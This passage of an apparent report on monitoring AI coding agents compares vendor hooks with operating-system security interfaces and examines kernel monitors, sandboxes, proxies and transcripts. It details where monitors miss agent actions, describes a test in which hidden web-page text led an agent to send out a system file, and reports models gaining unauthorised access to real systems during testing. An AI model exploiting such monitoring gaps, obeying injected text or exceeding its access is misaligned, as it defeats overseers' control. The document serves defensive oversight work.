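On a Mac, security products use Apple's Endpoint Security framework. A product's monitoring program, which Apple calls a client, selects which types of event to receive. Huntress' *Endpoint Security in a macOS World* distinguishes notify events, which report something that has already happened, from authorize events, for which the system waits for the client's response. Apple also controls who can build a client, because each one needs a special permission from Apple that is tied to a developer account.

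The names make it easy to tell observing from blocking. With the agent hooks described earlier, customers have to check each event's documentation to see whether the handler can stop the action.

Each authorize event has a deadline. According to Apple's *deadline* documentation, the system may terminate a client that does not answer in time, or restart it if it is a system extension. After repeated failures, the system may refuse to let the client reconnect. In *My EndpointSecurity Client process is kicked by OS on Mac sleep/wake cycle*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an engineer suspected that the system first removes the late client from the approval process, which lets normal operation continue, and then terminates it. If so, one slow answer could also leave later actions unchecked until the client restarts.

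A client cannot count on having all the time that its deadline appears to allow. In another thread, *Endpoint Security Framework deadline*, a developer reported that the system ended the client after five or six seconds, although the stated deadline was 15. Apple's engineer attributed the difference to a mismatch between what the deadline means and the information available to the client.

According to Apple's *es_set_deadline_miss_mode(_:_:)*, by default the system still ends a client that misses its deadline, but a developer can now select a fail-closed mode and leave the deadline to the kernel. The mode also applies when the queue of waiting events is full and the system drops an authorize event, which no timeout setting would catch. The system normally allows the action in that case, but denies it in fail-closed mode.

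In *New EndpointSecurity helper functions*, an Apple security engineer explained how a client can detect when the system has already answered for it. If the client replies late, it gets an error that identifies the reply as a duplicate. A developer who counts these errors can measure how often the client misses its deadline.

### How endpoint sensors fail

EDR products build on interfaces like these and fail in a few general ways. A program may interfere with a sensor that runs inside it. A sensor elsewhere may receive no event for an action, or someone with sufficient privileges may disable it. The sensor may also record the action correctly, but nobody reviews the record. In November 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, about a simulated attack it had carried out at the request of a critical infrastructure organization.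 The organization detected some of the activity but did not respond promptly to malicious network traffic. According to the summary in WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the organization relied too heavily on EDR software on individual computers and had too few protections in the network.

EDR makers have responded by moving more of their sensors from the watched programs into the kernel, although a faulty kernel component can crash the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's did on a large scale in 2024. They have also made sensors harder to switch off, added alerts for sensors that stop reporting, and combined endpoint data with records from networks and user accounts. Reed's *Insights from CISA's red team findings and the evolution of EDR* (IBM) treats excessive trust in EDR as a familiar problem. Some makers also sell a service in which their own analysts review alerts, since better sensors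 do not help if nobody reads the alerts.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Agent hooks and operating systems share several problems. In both, developers can add a feature before anyone adds the matching check, as happened with io_uring and with file edits in Codex.

Garfinkel's warning against reimplementing the operating system applies to handlers that read shell commands. To predict which programs a command will start, a handler has to interpret the text as the shell would, and any difference between the two interpretations can lead to a wrong decision. If a handler inspects a script and approves it, the file may still change before it runs. A runtime could avoid this problem by running the exact copy that the handler examined, much as Janus had the kernel use the copied file name.

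Static analysis could probably help too. An analyst could label each tool call as unchecked until it passes through the hook, then look for routes through the runtime that execute an unchecked call. This would be much less work for a runtime with a few dozen tools than for the Linux kernel, and the vendor could repeat it for every release. Outsiders could do it wherever the source code is public, as it is for the Codex command-line program. But even a perfect result would establish only that hooks report every tool call, not that they report every effect that matters.

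Two differences weaken the comparison between Linux and an agent's runtime. Zhang and colleagues could list the types of data that Linux has to protect, and each operation on that data has a fairly definite meaning, which a shell command lacks. The kernel also carries out operations for a command's programs while they run, so its developers can add a hook where one is missing. An agent's vendor cannot cover a child process by adding a hook to the runtime, because the child process opens files without going through the runtime.

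Tests of ActPlane showed that a kernel monitor still misses changes inside a separate service. Unlike hook logs, it also does not connect an action to a user's request.

The two fields also differ in the adversary they assume. Many of Garfinkel's examples require a program that deliberately changes a file or a socket at the right moment. A coding agent is unlikely to do this by honest mistake, so a customer worried mainly about accidents can give check-to-use gaps a lower priority. Missing hooks remain just as important, since an agent may use an unhooked tool simply because it suits the task. If hostile text in a web page or document could influence the agent, the customer can no longer assume honest mistakes, and check-to-use gaps matter more.

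Audit coverage for io_uring in Linux took more than two years, even though developers outside the project could read its code, argue with its maintainer in public and write the missing hooks themselves. Many agent runtimes are closed, so a customer who finds a missing hook can report it, but only the vendor can add it.

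## Why vendors expose some inspection points and not others

If only the vendor can add a missing hook, customers need some idea of what the vendor gains or loses by adding it. Vendors describe their hooks in detail but rarely explain why an event lacks one. The table therefore distinguishes between reasons vendors have given and reasons inferred from what they sell and how they build it.

| Reason | Effect on hooks | Status for AI agents |
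|---|---|---|
| Sales to large companies | More | Customer demand documented; effect on sales inferred |
| Customers' trust | More | Inferred |
| Outside developers | More | Documented |
| Speed | Fewer | Documented |
| Stability | Fewer | Documented |
| Support costs | Fewer | Inferred |
| Trade secrets | Fewer | Documented for a model's reasoning; inferred for hooks |
| Legal exposure | Fewer | Inferred |
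| The vendor's own security products | Fewer, or better ones for itself | Inferred; rivals have alleged it about Windows |

### Reasons to add hooks

The evidence of demand comes mostly from companies that sell security products. Shteinberg (2026) announced Microsoft's protection for agents on users' computers in *The next frontier in endpoint security* and wrote that most security teams "can't see this activity at all". According to Shteinberg, these teams had been asking to compare an agent's activity with records of processes, files and networks, and to search for agents with risky settings. The announcement is marketing, but it fits with the effort Anthropic and OpenAI have put into hooks that only an administrator can change, since individual developers have little use for such hooks.

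OpenAI addresses outside developers more directly than any other audience. It introduces hooks as "an extensibility framework" and suggests using them to log conversations, scan prompts for pasted keys, turn conversations into lasting memories, run a check when a turn ends, and adjust prompts for a particular folder. These uses include both oversight and convenience. Codex also sets two variables with Claude in their names so that existing plugin hooks keep working, which makes it easier for developers to support both products.

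Coverage is uneven partly because vendors design hooks for developers who extend the product. These developers need events at useful moments, such as the end of a turn, and can usually work around a missing one, whereas people overseeing the product need an event for every relevant action. A vendor can therefore meet developers' needs and still leave large gaps in oversight without meaning to hide anything.

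### Reasons to hold back

A blocking hook makes the agent wait. Suppose a handler takes a tenth of a second to start and answer. Over 300 tool calls that adds 30 seconds, which few users would notice in a long session. But suppose the vendor also offered a blocking event for each file that a command opens. The illustrative test run described earlier opened 9,400 files, so the delay for that one command would be

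9,400 × 0.1 = 940 seconds,

or nearly 16 minutes. A vendor could reduce the delay by evaluating simple rules itself instead of starting a script each time, but that is a different and larger piece of engineering. Microsoft gives speed as an advantage of inspecting agents at hooks: each scan is a quick check at one point "rather than continuous monitoring of the agent process", so it adds little delay.

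Stability matters because customers build on whatever the vendor publishes. OpenAI tells handlers where to find the conversation transcript but warns that the transcript's format may change. It also still accepts an older format for denials and an older name for the hooks feature. Each published event is one more thing the vendor has to keep working while the product changes every few days. A vendor may reasonably wait until a tool is stable before committing to an event for it, but customers have no hook on the tool until then.

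The same promises probably also create support costs. When a customer's handler is slow or wrongly refuses a call, the agent seems broken to the user, who may complain to its vendor. Exposing more events leads to more such cases on more operating systems.

The best evidence that vendors limit inspection to protect trade secrets concerns model reasoning rather than hooks. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it chose not to show users the model's raw reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. A similar motive could apply to tools on the vendor's servers, since a detailed record of a web search might reveal how the search works. However, OpenAI has not given that as the reason for the missing hook, and a simpler explanation is that the tool runs separately, on OpenAI's servers.

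Legal exposure may also affect which inspection points vendors expose, though this too is an inference. A vendor that calls its hooks a complete security control could face legal claims when an action gets past them. Hooks also pass prompts and tool results, which may contain personal data, to other companies' software. Some of the wording in vendors' documentation could reflect caution about liability, or it could simply be an honest description of how the hooks work.

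The remaining possible reason is competition with the vendor's own security products. There is little direct evidence about this for agents, but Microsoft and other security companies have argued about it over Windows for twenty years.

### PatchGuard and the complaints of 2006

On 32-bit Windows, many security products created their own inspection points by altering the kernel in memory. They often changed the table that directs each system call to the code that handles it, so that the product's code ran first. Microsoft did not support these changes. A Windows update could break them, two products could interfere with each other, and malware used the same method to hide.

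Microsoft introduced PatchGuard, officially Kernel Patch Protection, with 64-bit editions of Windows in 2005. It periodically checks protected parts of the kernel and halts the computer if it finds an alteration. Security companies could still run drivers inside the kernel, but they now depended on Microsoft's interfaces.

Few customers ran 64-bit Windows at first, so the dispute intensified only in 2006, as Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. Symantec and McAfee complained that PatchGuard disabled some of their products' features, including ones that blocked suspicious behaviour and kept malware from shutting the products down. Microsoft, which had just begun selling its own consumer security product, OneCare, replied that exceptions for trusted companies would weaken the protection for everyone and that its own products had to follow the same rule. Sophos, a competitor of Symantec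 and McAfee, said it could protect Vista without altering the kernel.

In October 2006 Microsoft agreed to supply more interfaces but kept PatchGuard. The new interfaces reached customers in early 2008, with the first service pack for Vista. One lets a driver block a process from starting. Another lets a driver limit one process's access to another, which helps a security product stay running.

For about a year after Vista's release, companies that had relied on altering the kernel could no longer do so on 64-bit machines and did not yet have the full replacement. Microsoft had a sound technical reason for blocking these changes with PatchGuard, but the delay still hurt its rivals. The same can happen when an agent's vendor removes an informal way of observing the agent before offering a hook to replace it.

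### The undertaking of 2009

In October 2009, Microsoft announced revised proposals in a long-running European Commission competition case against it. They included disclosing certain programming interfaces that its own security products used, though most of the case was about other matters, such as browsers and file formats. Microsoft described the disclosure as a response to feedback from security software vendors (Microsoft, 2009).

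In a public undertaking to the Commission on 16 December, Microsoft (2009) promised to ensure that any Windows interfaces its own security products call are "documented and available for use by third-party security software products". The duty is ongoing, so it also covers new interfaces. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft may instead license it to security companies, without royalties and on fair terms.

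Let M be the set of Windows interfaces that Microsoft's security products call, and T the set available to other companies' products. The promise is

M ⊆ T.

This promise gives rivals the same access as Microsoft's own products, but it does not guarantee complete oversight. If Microsoft's products have no interface for inspecting some activity, Microsoft does not have to create one. The interfaces also do not have to be in the kernel, so Microsoft could move all security products out of the kernel if it moved its own as well.

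The terms for security products are also weaker than those for other software. For software that connects to products such as Windows, Office and SharePoint, Microsoft promised complete and accurate information, backed by a warranty, and access to the tests it used itself. Those terms cover only the undertaking's section on interoperability, and the promise about security interfaces is in a separate section. A rival security vendor therefore gets documentation and access, but no stated right to run Microsoft's tests. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Beefs Up Interoperability Agreements* (2009) reported that the Commission said it would "carefully monitor" the undertaking's effect on the market.

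### The outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update was a data file with new detection rules for CrowdStrike's sensor, part of which runs in the kernel. The rules called for 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20, so the sensor tried to read memory outside the valid range. In an ordinary program, this error would have crashed only that program, but in kernel code it crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, until they were repaired by hand.

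A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the 2009 agreement prevented Microsoft from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off macOS. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised the concern with the Commission. The agreement requires equal access and does not mention the kernel, so its wording supports the Commission. Microsoft's position makes more sense in practical terms, because the company could not easily close the kernel to rivals while its own security product still used it.

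In September 2024 Microsoft met security companies and government officials to discuss changes. Sophos, which took part, said one theme was how Windows could reduce security companies' need for kernel drivers and similar techniques. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a new platform that would let partners start building products to run outside the kernel (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Windows Security Platform*, 2025). The partners included CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Sophos, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure.

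Running outside the kernel would not have fixed the faulty file, so Microsoft has also addressed how companies test and release updates. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, Microsoft's David Weston said that membership of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's programme for antimalware companies, now involves commitments on testing and incident handling.

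### The Windows platform in late 2026

Microsoft announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available on Windows 11. A security product runs as an ordinary program and registers for events. Microsoft's own code collects the events from the operating system, passes them to the product and can enforce the product's decision. Windows can recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup.

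The first release covers activity in files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks processes, files and other resources in Windows. Microsoft does not list network traffic, so security companies presumably still need the older interfaces for it.

Microsoft also promises in its post that products can block events "as appropriate", but doesn't specify which events. For its analysis *Windows Endpoint Security Platform*, Elastic Security Labs, whose parent company sells a competing product, examined a preview version with a kernel debugger. According to the summary in Elastic's *Endpoint Protection & Security*, the preview informed a security product that a process was starting but showed no way for the product to block it. Microsoft may have added that ability before the release. A security company should test for it, because the older kernel interface already allows such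 blocking.

Few customers can use the platform yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products for the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027. ESET's product is due that February, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due by the middle of that year. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, so part of its sensor will evidently stay in the kernel for now.

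### Stability and competition

Microsoft's stability argument is strong, and the 2024 outage is direct evidence for it. Apple's decisions also support it. Apple does not sell a rival to CrowdStrike's product, but in 2019 it began moving security products out of the macOS kernel and gave them the Endpoint Security framework to use instead. A company can therefore have good reason to close its kernel even when it has little to gain in the security market.

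Some risk remains in the new design, though. Microsoft's code still interacts with the operating system on the products' behalf, and products that rely on the platform will share its faults. When each company had its own driver, a mistake in one affected only that company's customers. If the shared platform omits an event, every product that has no other source for it will miss it.

The rivals are concerned that Microsoft decides which events they receive while also selling Defender, which competes with their products. Microsoft also decides who may join the Microsoft Virus Initiative and says it does not accept every applicant. In April 2026, Microsoft said that most Windows 11 users did not need another company's antivirus product, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft has responded to the concern by saying that it has an interest in a varied market. A Microsoft representative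 quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* felt "very agnostic" about products and thought the platform might create openings for new companies.

Such statements matter less than which interfaces Defender uses. If Defender relies on the same platform as its rivals, Microsoft will have a commercial reason to fix missing events, because they would weaken its own product. If Defender keeps private access to better information, rivals will have a much stronger complaint. A preview of Defender early in 2027 is not enough to show which will happen, since a product can use the platform for some events and its own driver for others.

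### Microsoft's three roles with AI agents

Microsoft is in a similar position with agents. Through its subsidiary GitHub, it sells Copilot CLI, a terminal agent, and decides which hooks the agent has. It also sells Defender, which can inspect agents through their hooks. *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) states that the new agent features require a particular Defender licence and are unavailable to customers who use another company's endpoint product.

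So far the evidence does not show that Microsoft reserves better hooks for itself. Its Defender documentation refers to the public hook documentation for both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and other security companies can write handlers for the same hooks. Defender's protection initially covered both Microsoft's own agent and a competitor's. Codex and OpenClaw were to follow. Microsoft did not explain the order, which could reflect the work needed to support each agent.

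Owning the security product may encourage Microsoft to add hooks, since Defender works better when agents expose more. The risk to customers is that Microsoft adds the events Defender needs and neglects those that only other products would use. Customers can apply the parity condition from 2009 by asking Microsoft whether Defender receives anything from Copilot CLI that another company's handler cannot. A rival that builds a handler can also look for signs of a difference.

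Companies that do not sell endpoint security can fail the same test. For example, Claude Code's own permission rules cover @ mentions of files, but `PreToolUse` handlers miss them. Anthropic documents this difference, and it has an innocent explanation, since a person has chosen to share the file. Still, customers comparing a vendor's own controls with an outside product should ask whether both act at the same points.

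The available evidence suggests that the gaps in vendors' hooks are more likely to result from ordinary engineering priorities than from concealment. OpenAI publishes the limits of its tool hook, which a company trying to hide its blind spots would be unlikely to do, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have closed gaps in their hooks. Vendors may still leave open the gaps that are expensive to close, and publishing a limit can shift responsibility to the customer.

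Only the runtime can connect an action to the user's request, for example by showing that a deletion was part of a clean-up the user wanted. Some inspection points therefore have to be in the vendor's product, even if someone else chooses them.

### Customers and contracts

A large customer can negotiate for hooks before it buys. The contract could list the events that must trigger a hook, state whether each hook can block the action, require notice before the vendor ships a tool without a hook, and specify what happens when a handler fails. It could also follow the 2009 undertaking by requiring timely documentation, the same interfaces that the vendor's own products use, and access to the vendor's tests.

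A contract can set more specific rules about events inside an agent than any other source, because the parties can name the product and its tools. But it binds only those two parties, and small customers usually have to accept standard terms. Most of these contracts are private, so there is little public evidence of how often customers have obtained rules this specific.

One customer's contract clause may still help others, because a vendor that has built an event for a large buyer can release it to everyone with little extra work. Sales to large companies could plausibly increase the number of hooks this way, but no vendor discussed here has attributed a particular hook to a contract.

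### Open telemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of what software does. Its conventions for generative AI include operations for creating an agent, invoking an agent and executing a tool. The record of a tool execution has fields for the tool's name and the call's identifier. The fields for the call's arguments and result are optional because they can be large and may contain sensitive data.

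The conventions are fairly detailed about an agent's loop, and a common format makes it easier for customers to compare products. But the conventions only cover how to record an event if a developer chooses to record it, so a vendor can still leave tool calls unreported. They also give outside software no way to block a call. In late 2025 the project still classed them as in development, so names and fields could change.

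### Logging standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24970 is a planned international standard for logging by AI systems. The scope of its 2025 draft covers general capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use alongside a risk management system. This could help a company decide what a good log entry contains and why to keep one. Because the standard is meant for every kind of AI system, from medical devices to hiring tools, it is unlikely to specify whether a coding agent needs a hook on background commands. Providers have to decide such details through their own risk assessments.

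Article 12 of the EU AI Act has legal force but is no more detailed about agents. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or be substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

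The Act lists what logs must contain for only one group of high-risk systems, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention tool calls, child processes or MCP servers. It requires only recording, so a provider could comply with it without offering customers any hook that can block an action.

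Most coding agents would fall outside Article 12, which applies to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use. The listed uses include screening job applicants and acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but not writing software. If a company adapts a coding agent to rank applicants, the agent could come within the Act, even though the same product does not when used for programming.

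The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. Until then, a customer who needs to see a particular event inside an agent has to get the vendor to expose it, by request or contract, or find a record of its effect elsewhere.

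## Adding records that the agent's vendor does not control

An agent's effects can leave records on the computer where it runs, on the network, or in the service it changes. A record is independent if the agent's vendor does not control what produces it. Storing a log somewhere safe does not make it independent. For example, Claude Code can send its event log straight to the customer's server, which stops anyone on the laptop from rewriting it later, but Anthropic still determines which events the log contains.

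Four layers can supply records or limit what the agent can do:

| Layer | What it captures | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process and file monitoring in the operating system | Program starts, file changes and connections, whichever tool caused them | Work on other machines; the reason for an action | The customer or its security company, within the interfaces that the system's maker provides |
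| Sandbox around the agent and its child processes | Refused actions, if it keeps a log | Actions it permits | The vendor, if the sandbox comes with the agent; the customer, if the agent runs in the customer's own container or virtual machine |
| Network proxy | Destinations, times and amounts of data; contents if the proxy decrypts them | Actions on the machine; traffic that takes another route | Whoever supplies the proxy, which may be the vendor |
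| Logs of the services the agent uses | Changes to records, and the account that made them | Whether an agent or a person used the account; often, reads | The service's operator |

### Monitoring on the machine

Operating-system monitoring comes closest to covering a whole command, because every child process makes system calls, whatever started it. *Agent-Warden* does this on Linux with eBPF, a mechanism for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. In its main test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, which was later read by a separate program that the agent had not started. Langfuse, a tool that records events inside agent applications, captured nothing that connected the script to the program. Agent-Warden connected them in all 30 runs, with each of its two ways of storing labels and on both test machines. In a synthetic workload that repeated process starts and file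 operations 1,000 times, the monitoring increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

The researchers designed that scenario around their own rules, so the 30 successes show that the method is repeatable but don't measure how much of an ordinary session it would capture. Agent-Warden does not yet cover io_uring, files that a program maps into its memory, or network connections. It keeps its labels in memory, so they disappear when the machine restarts and sometimes when memory runs short. It also assumes that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. Monitors on the same machine as the agent generally depend on this assumption, which is a good reason not to run agents with administrator rights.

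### Sandboxes and their suppliers

By default, the sandbox that comes with Codex lets the agent's commands and their child processes write only to the project folder and blocks their network access. But it mainly restricts actions rather than recording them, so within those limits a test run can change any file in the project without producing a log entry.

OpenAI supplies Codex's sandbox and defines its settings, so a customer who uses it still depends on the vendor. The customer can instead run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine that the customer manages. If Codex's own Linux sandbox cannot run, OpenAI recommends using a container, and its example includes a firewall that allows only listed destinations. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in the container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can still send out anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

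The customer also has to check that the boundary is in place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

### Network records

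Codex has an optional proxy that applies the customer's list of permitted destinations to every program a command starts. The proxy is off by default. If a customer allows network access without turning on the proxy, those programs can connect to any outside server. OpenAI describes the proxy's check of host names as "best-effort" and advises customers who expect hostile name servers to add controls at a lower layer.

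A firewall on the company's own network is such a control, and it is independent of OpenAI. However, it usually cannot identify which program on a laptop opened a connection, and it covers the laptop only while its traffic passes through that network.

Most traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only passes it along can record where data went and how much, but not its contents. To record the contents, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which works only if the agent's machine trusts the proxy's certificate. When the model runs on the vendor's servers, its tool requests cross the network to reach the runtime, so a decrypting proxy between the two can also record tool calls without a hook. The proxy still does not record what a command does locally.

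### Logs kept by other services

The logs of outside services seldom distinguish an agent from the person whose account it uses. Anthropic confirms that Claude Code acts under the developer's identity in sessions the developer starts, and has no service account of its own. In Claude Tag, which people use from Slack, Claude works under an identity owned by the organisation. This separates the agent's actions from those of individual staff, but the service's log then does not show who requested them. Elsewhere, a customer can get a similar separation by giving the agent its own accounts in the services that matter most.

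The customer can match code changes exactly between Claude Code's log and the site that hosts the code. Since v2.1.269, Claude Code can log the hash of each commit (a saved set of changes) that the agent makes through a shell command. The hosting site lists the same hash, so the customer doesn't have to compare times. This works only if the customer has turned on detailed logging of tool calls.

### Joining a tool call to its effects

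Suppose a customer has a hook log and an operating-system record of the same `npm test`. Connecting them takes several kinds of evidence:

1. Identifiers. Claude Code gives each tool call an identifier, which appears both in the message to the hook and in its event log. Another identifier connects the call to the user's prompt.
2. Process tree. The monitor finds the shell that Claude Code started and collects its descendants, with their files and connections.
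3. Time and text. If several shells are running, the monitor compares their start times and commands with those in the hook log.

The identifiers link Anthropic's own records to one another exactly, but the operating system's records don't contain them. Anthropic's beta tracing feature partly solves this. When it is on, Claude Code passes shell commands an identifier for the current tool call in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. A program that reads the variable can attach the identifier to its own records. An ordinary test tool may well ignore the variable, though a monitor with enough access could in principle read it from the process.

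This link can disappear when a customer adds another record. If the customer routes Claude Code's model requests through a custom proxy, Claude Code stops passing the variable by default, because some proxies reject the matching label on network requests. The customer has to turn the variable back on with a separate setting.

Process trees can also be misleading. The operating system reuses process numbers, so records need start times to tell processes apart. When a parent exits before its child, the operating system assigns the child a new parent, often a background service. *Agent-Warden* acknowledges that it can then link the child's activity to that service instead of the process that started the child. It also deliberately allows some false links by marking a parent as connected to its child's activity when the child ends, even if the parent never used the child's output.

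Time is the weakest evidence when an agent does several things at once. *AgentSight*, by Zheng and colleagues, combines the process tree with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after each model response, and also looks for file names, addresses and commands that appear in both the response and a system call. Suppose six subagents work on one machine, and each receives a model response every five seconds on average, at random times. The other five together receive one response per second. For an effect that belongs to one subagent, the chance that another subagent's response falls in the preceding half second is

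1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

With a 0.1-second window, the chance is about 10%, but the shorter window excludes more real effects. For example, a test run may open its first network connection a minute after the model requested the run.

An intact process tree resolves many of these cases, but not when two subagents start the same command at nearly the same moment, because both shells have the same parent and the same command text. Wong and Chen proposed linking a command only when exactly one process fits, which would leave both commands unlinked. For an investigator, a missing link is better than a wrong one recorded as certain, so a combined log should mark each link as exact, inferred or unknown.

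Even where a session begins and ends can be hard to determine. Clearing the conversation in Claude Code creates a new session identifier but does not restart the process, so a background program from the old session may still be running under the new one.

### How OpenAI combines its own records

On 8 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described how it oversees Codex inside the company. It wrote that ordinary security logs "mostly answer what happened": a process started, a file changed, or a program tried to connect to a server. Investigators still have to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted.

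When endpoint security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent examines the Codex logs for the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions, and any connections the network policy blocked. It then gives the security team an analysis that distinguishes between expected behaviour, harmless mistakes, and activity that needs escalation.

The endpoint software starts the triage, so OpenAI does not depend on Codex to report its own unusual behaviour. But the triage agent's explanation depends heavily on Codex's logs. If an alert concerns a child process that the logs do not mention, the agent can still read the user's request and the command, though it has to infer how they relate to the child process. OpenAI gives no figures for how many alerts the triage agent handles or how often its analysis is right.

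OpenAI supplies most of the other controls it describes, including the sandbox, the approval rules, an automatic reviewer that approves some requests in place of the user, the network proxy, the centrally managed settings and the activity logs. This does not make OpenAI less independent in the usual sense, because it is both vendor and customer and can add a missing event itself. Another company that copies the arrangement would get these controls from OpenAI, and its endpoint software may be the only part that OpenAI does not control.

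### Transcripts on the vendor's servers

In August 2026 Anthropic began offering large customers transcripts of Claude Code sessions through its Compliance API, an interface for audits and legal requests. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, customers do not have to deploy their own logging infrastructure. Anthropic records each conversation as the requests reach its servers, so neither the developer nor the agent can change the record by editing files on the laptop.

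These transcripts can fill some gaps in a hook log. When a user mentions a file with the @ sign, no `PreToolUse` hook fires, but the file's text goes to the model in the prompt, so it should appear in the transcript. The transcripts also do not depend on a working handler or matcher.

Session transcripts are limited by where Anthropic records them. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says they contain the requests to the model and its replies, "not what occurred on the device". In the earlier `npm test` example, the transcript contains the command and the printed result, as a hook log would, but nothing about the 31 files that changed.

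The interface does not return Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, sign in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console, or reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also excludes sessions covered by an agreement that Anthropic will keep no data. By default, it cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, although a customer can request up to about a megabyte. If the user cancels a request before the model finishes, the transcript lacks that response.

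An investigator also should not assume that a gap in a transcript means no record exists. Anthropic marks some messages as not captured, but notes that its data policies may withhold the content. It separately marks assistant messages that the client supplied as history if it could not match them to a response from its own servers.

The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), which presents the views of the security company Token Security, argues that endpoint software can reveal processes, files and settings that the vendor's cloud cannot. It adds that such software does not by itself connect an action to its owner, purpose and permissions. Token Security sells a product meant to make that connection, but both points agree with what Anthropic and OpenAI write about their own logs.

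### What Defender and CrowdStrike add

A security product from another company can still depend on the agent's vendor for its data. Microsoft Defender's agent protection, which is in preview, receives the user's prompt, each proposed tool call and each tool response through the agent's hooks. It scans them for prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in content that the agent reads, but does not continuously monitor the agent's process. Microsoft therefore relies on the agent's runtime for the data it judges, and the scan does not cover tools that have no hook.

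Microsoft therefore requires an agent that natively supports hooks. The preview also requires Windows, Defender Antivirus in active mode and beta updates. In audit mode, it raises an alert but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends reviewing these alerts for a week or two before blocking anything.

Defender for Endpoint also has its ordinary sensors for processes and files. Each prompt-injection alert includes a process tree, so an analyst can move from a suspicious prompt to the programs around it. The alert still begins at a hook, so Defender can catch activity that reached no hook only through its general detections.

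CrowdStrike also started with hooks. In *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (July 2026), it announced a connection to Claude Code's hooks. Customers set it up by adding a block of text to the settings file, without installing any software. According to CrowdStrike, the product can block dangerous tool calls and prompts that contain secrets, and can link events to a session and user. Because it uses hooks, it cannot see what a shell command does once the command starts.

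In September CrowdStrike (2026) announced Falcon Guardian, which joins prompts, tool calls and MCP activity to data from its own endpoint sensor. This addresses the gap directly because the sensor can record child processes that the hooks cannot report. CrowdStrike claims that the product establishes "a direct causal chain from prompt to runtime behavior and impact", but only for supported agents. The announcement gives no error rate for the join and no results for difficult cases, such as parallel subagents or jobs that start after a session. The announcement also mixes available features with unreleased ones.

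A further release from CrowdStrike (2026), published on 3 November, combines agent hooks, the endpoint sensor and inspection of network traffic on the endpoint, and adds a "kill switch" for unauthorised agents. If the three sources work as described, a failure in one need not hide the whole action. A customer evaluating the product should ask which of its detections still work when the agent's hooks send nothing.

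The sensor also helps with agents that nobody has connected to any hook. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's claim that one large company found 18,000 agents on its computers after approving only 300. The figure comes from the keynote that introduced Falcon Guardian, and it depends on what counts as one agent. Token Security commissioned a survey in which 82% of 418 IT and security professionals reported finding an unknown agent in the past year. Both companies profit from concern about unknown agents, but hooks do miss these agents entirely, and a process monitor can at least record that they ran.

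### Tracing an agent from outside

*AgentSight* tries to link an agent's messages to its actions without using the agent's hooks. Its kernel programs record process starts, file access and connections, and a filter discards events that do not come from the agent or its descendants. Other probes attach to the library that encrypts the agent's traffic, and copy messages to the model before encryption and messages from the model after decryption. A program outside the kernel then links the two streams, and a second AI model checks the result for suspicious behaviour.

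Zheng and colleagues measured how much the monitor slowed Claude Code on a Linux server. They ran each of three tasks three times with the monitor and three times without it. With the monitor, analysing a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a repository 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. With so few runs, some of the difference may be due to chance, but a slowdown of a few per cent is consistent with the results for Agent-Warden.

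The AgentSight paper describes a detection test on an agent that had to build a program. The agent's instructions led it to a web page with hidden text, which caused it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the sequence as an attack. This shows the combined record can be enough to recognise an attack, but a test with one planted attack cannot show how many others the system would miss or how many false alarms it would raise during ordinary work.

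The system that Zheng and colleagues built can miss some actions, although they argue that kernel monitoring leaves no system action unobserved. Its filter follows processes descended from the agent, so it would miss a job that the operating system's scheduler starts later. Its probes on encrypted traffic work only with the encryption libraries they target. If an agent carries its own version of such a library, the customer may get a full list of system events without the messages that explain them.

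### Checking effects at the boundary

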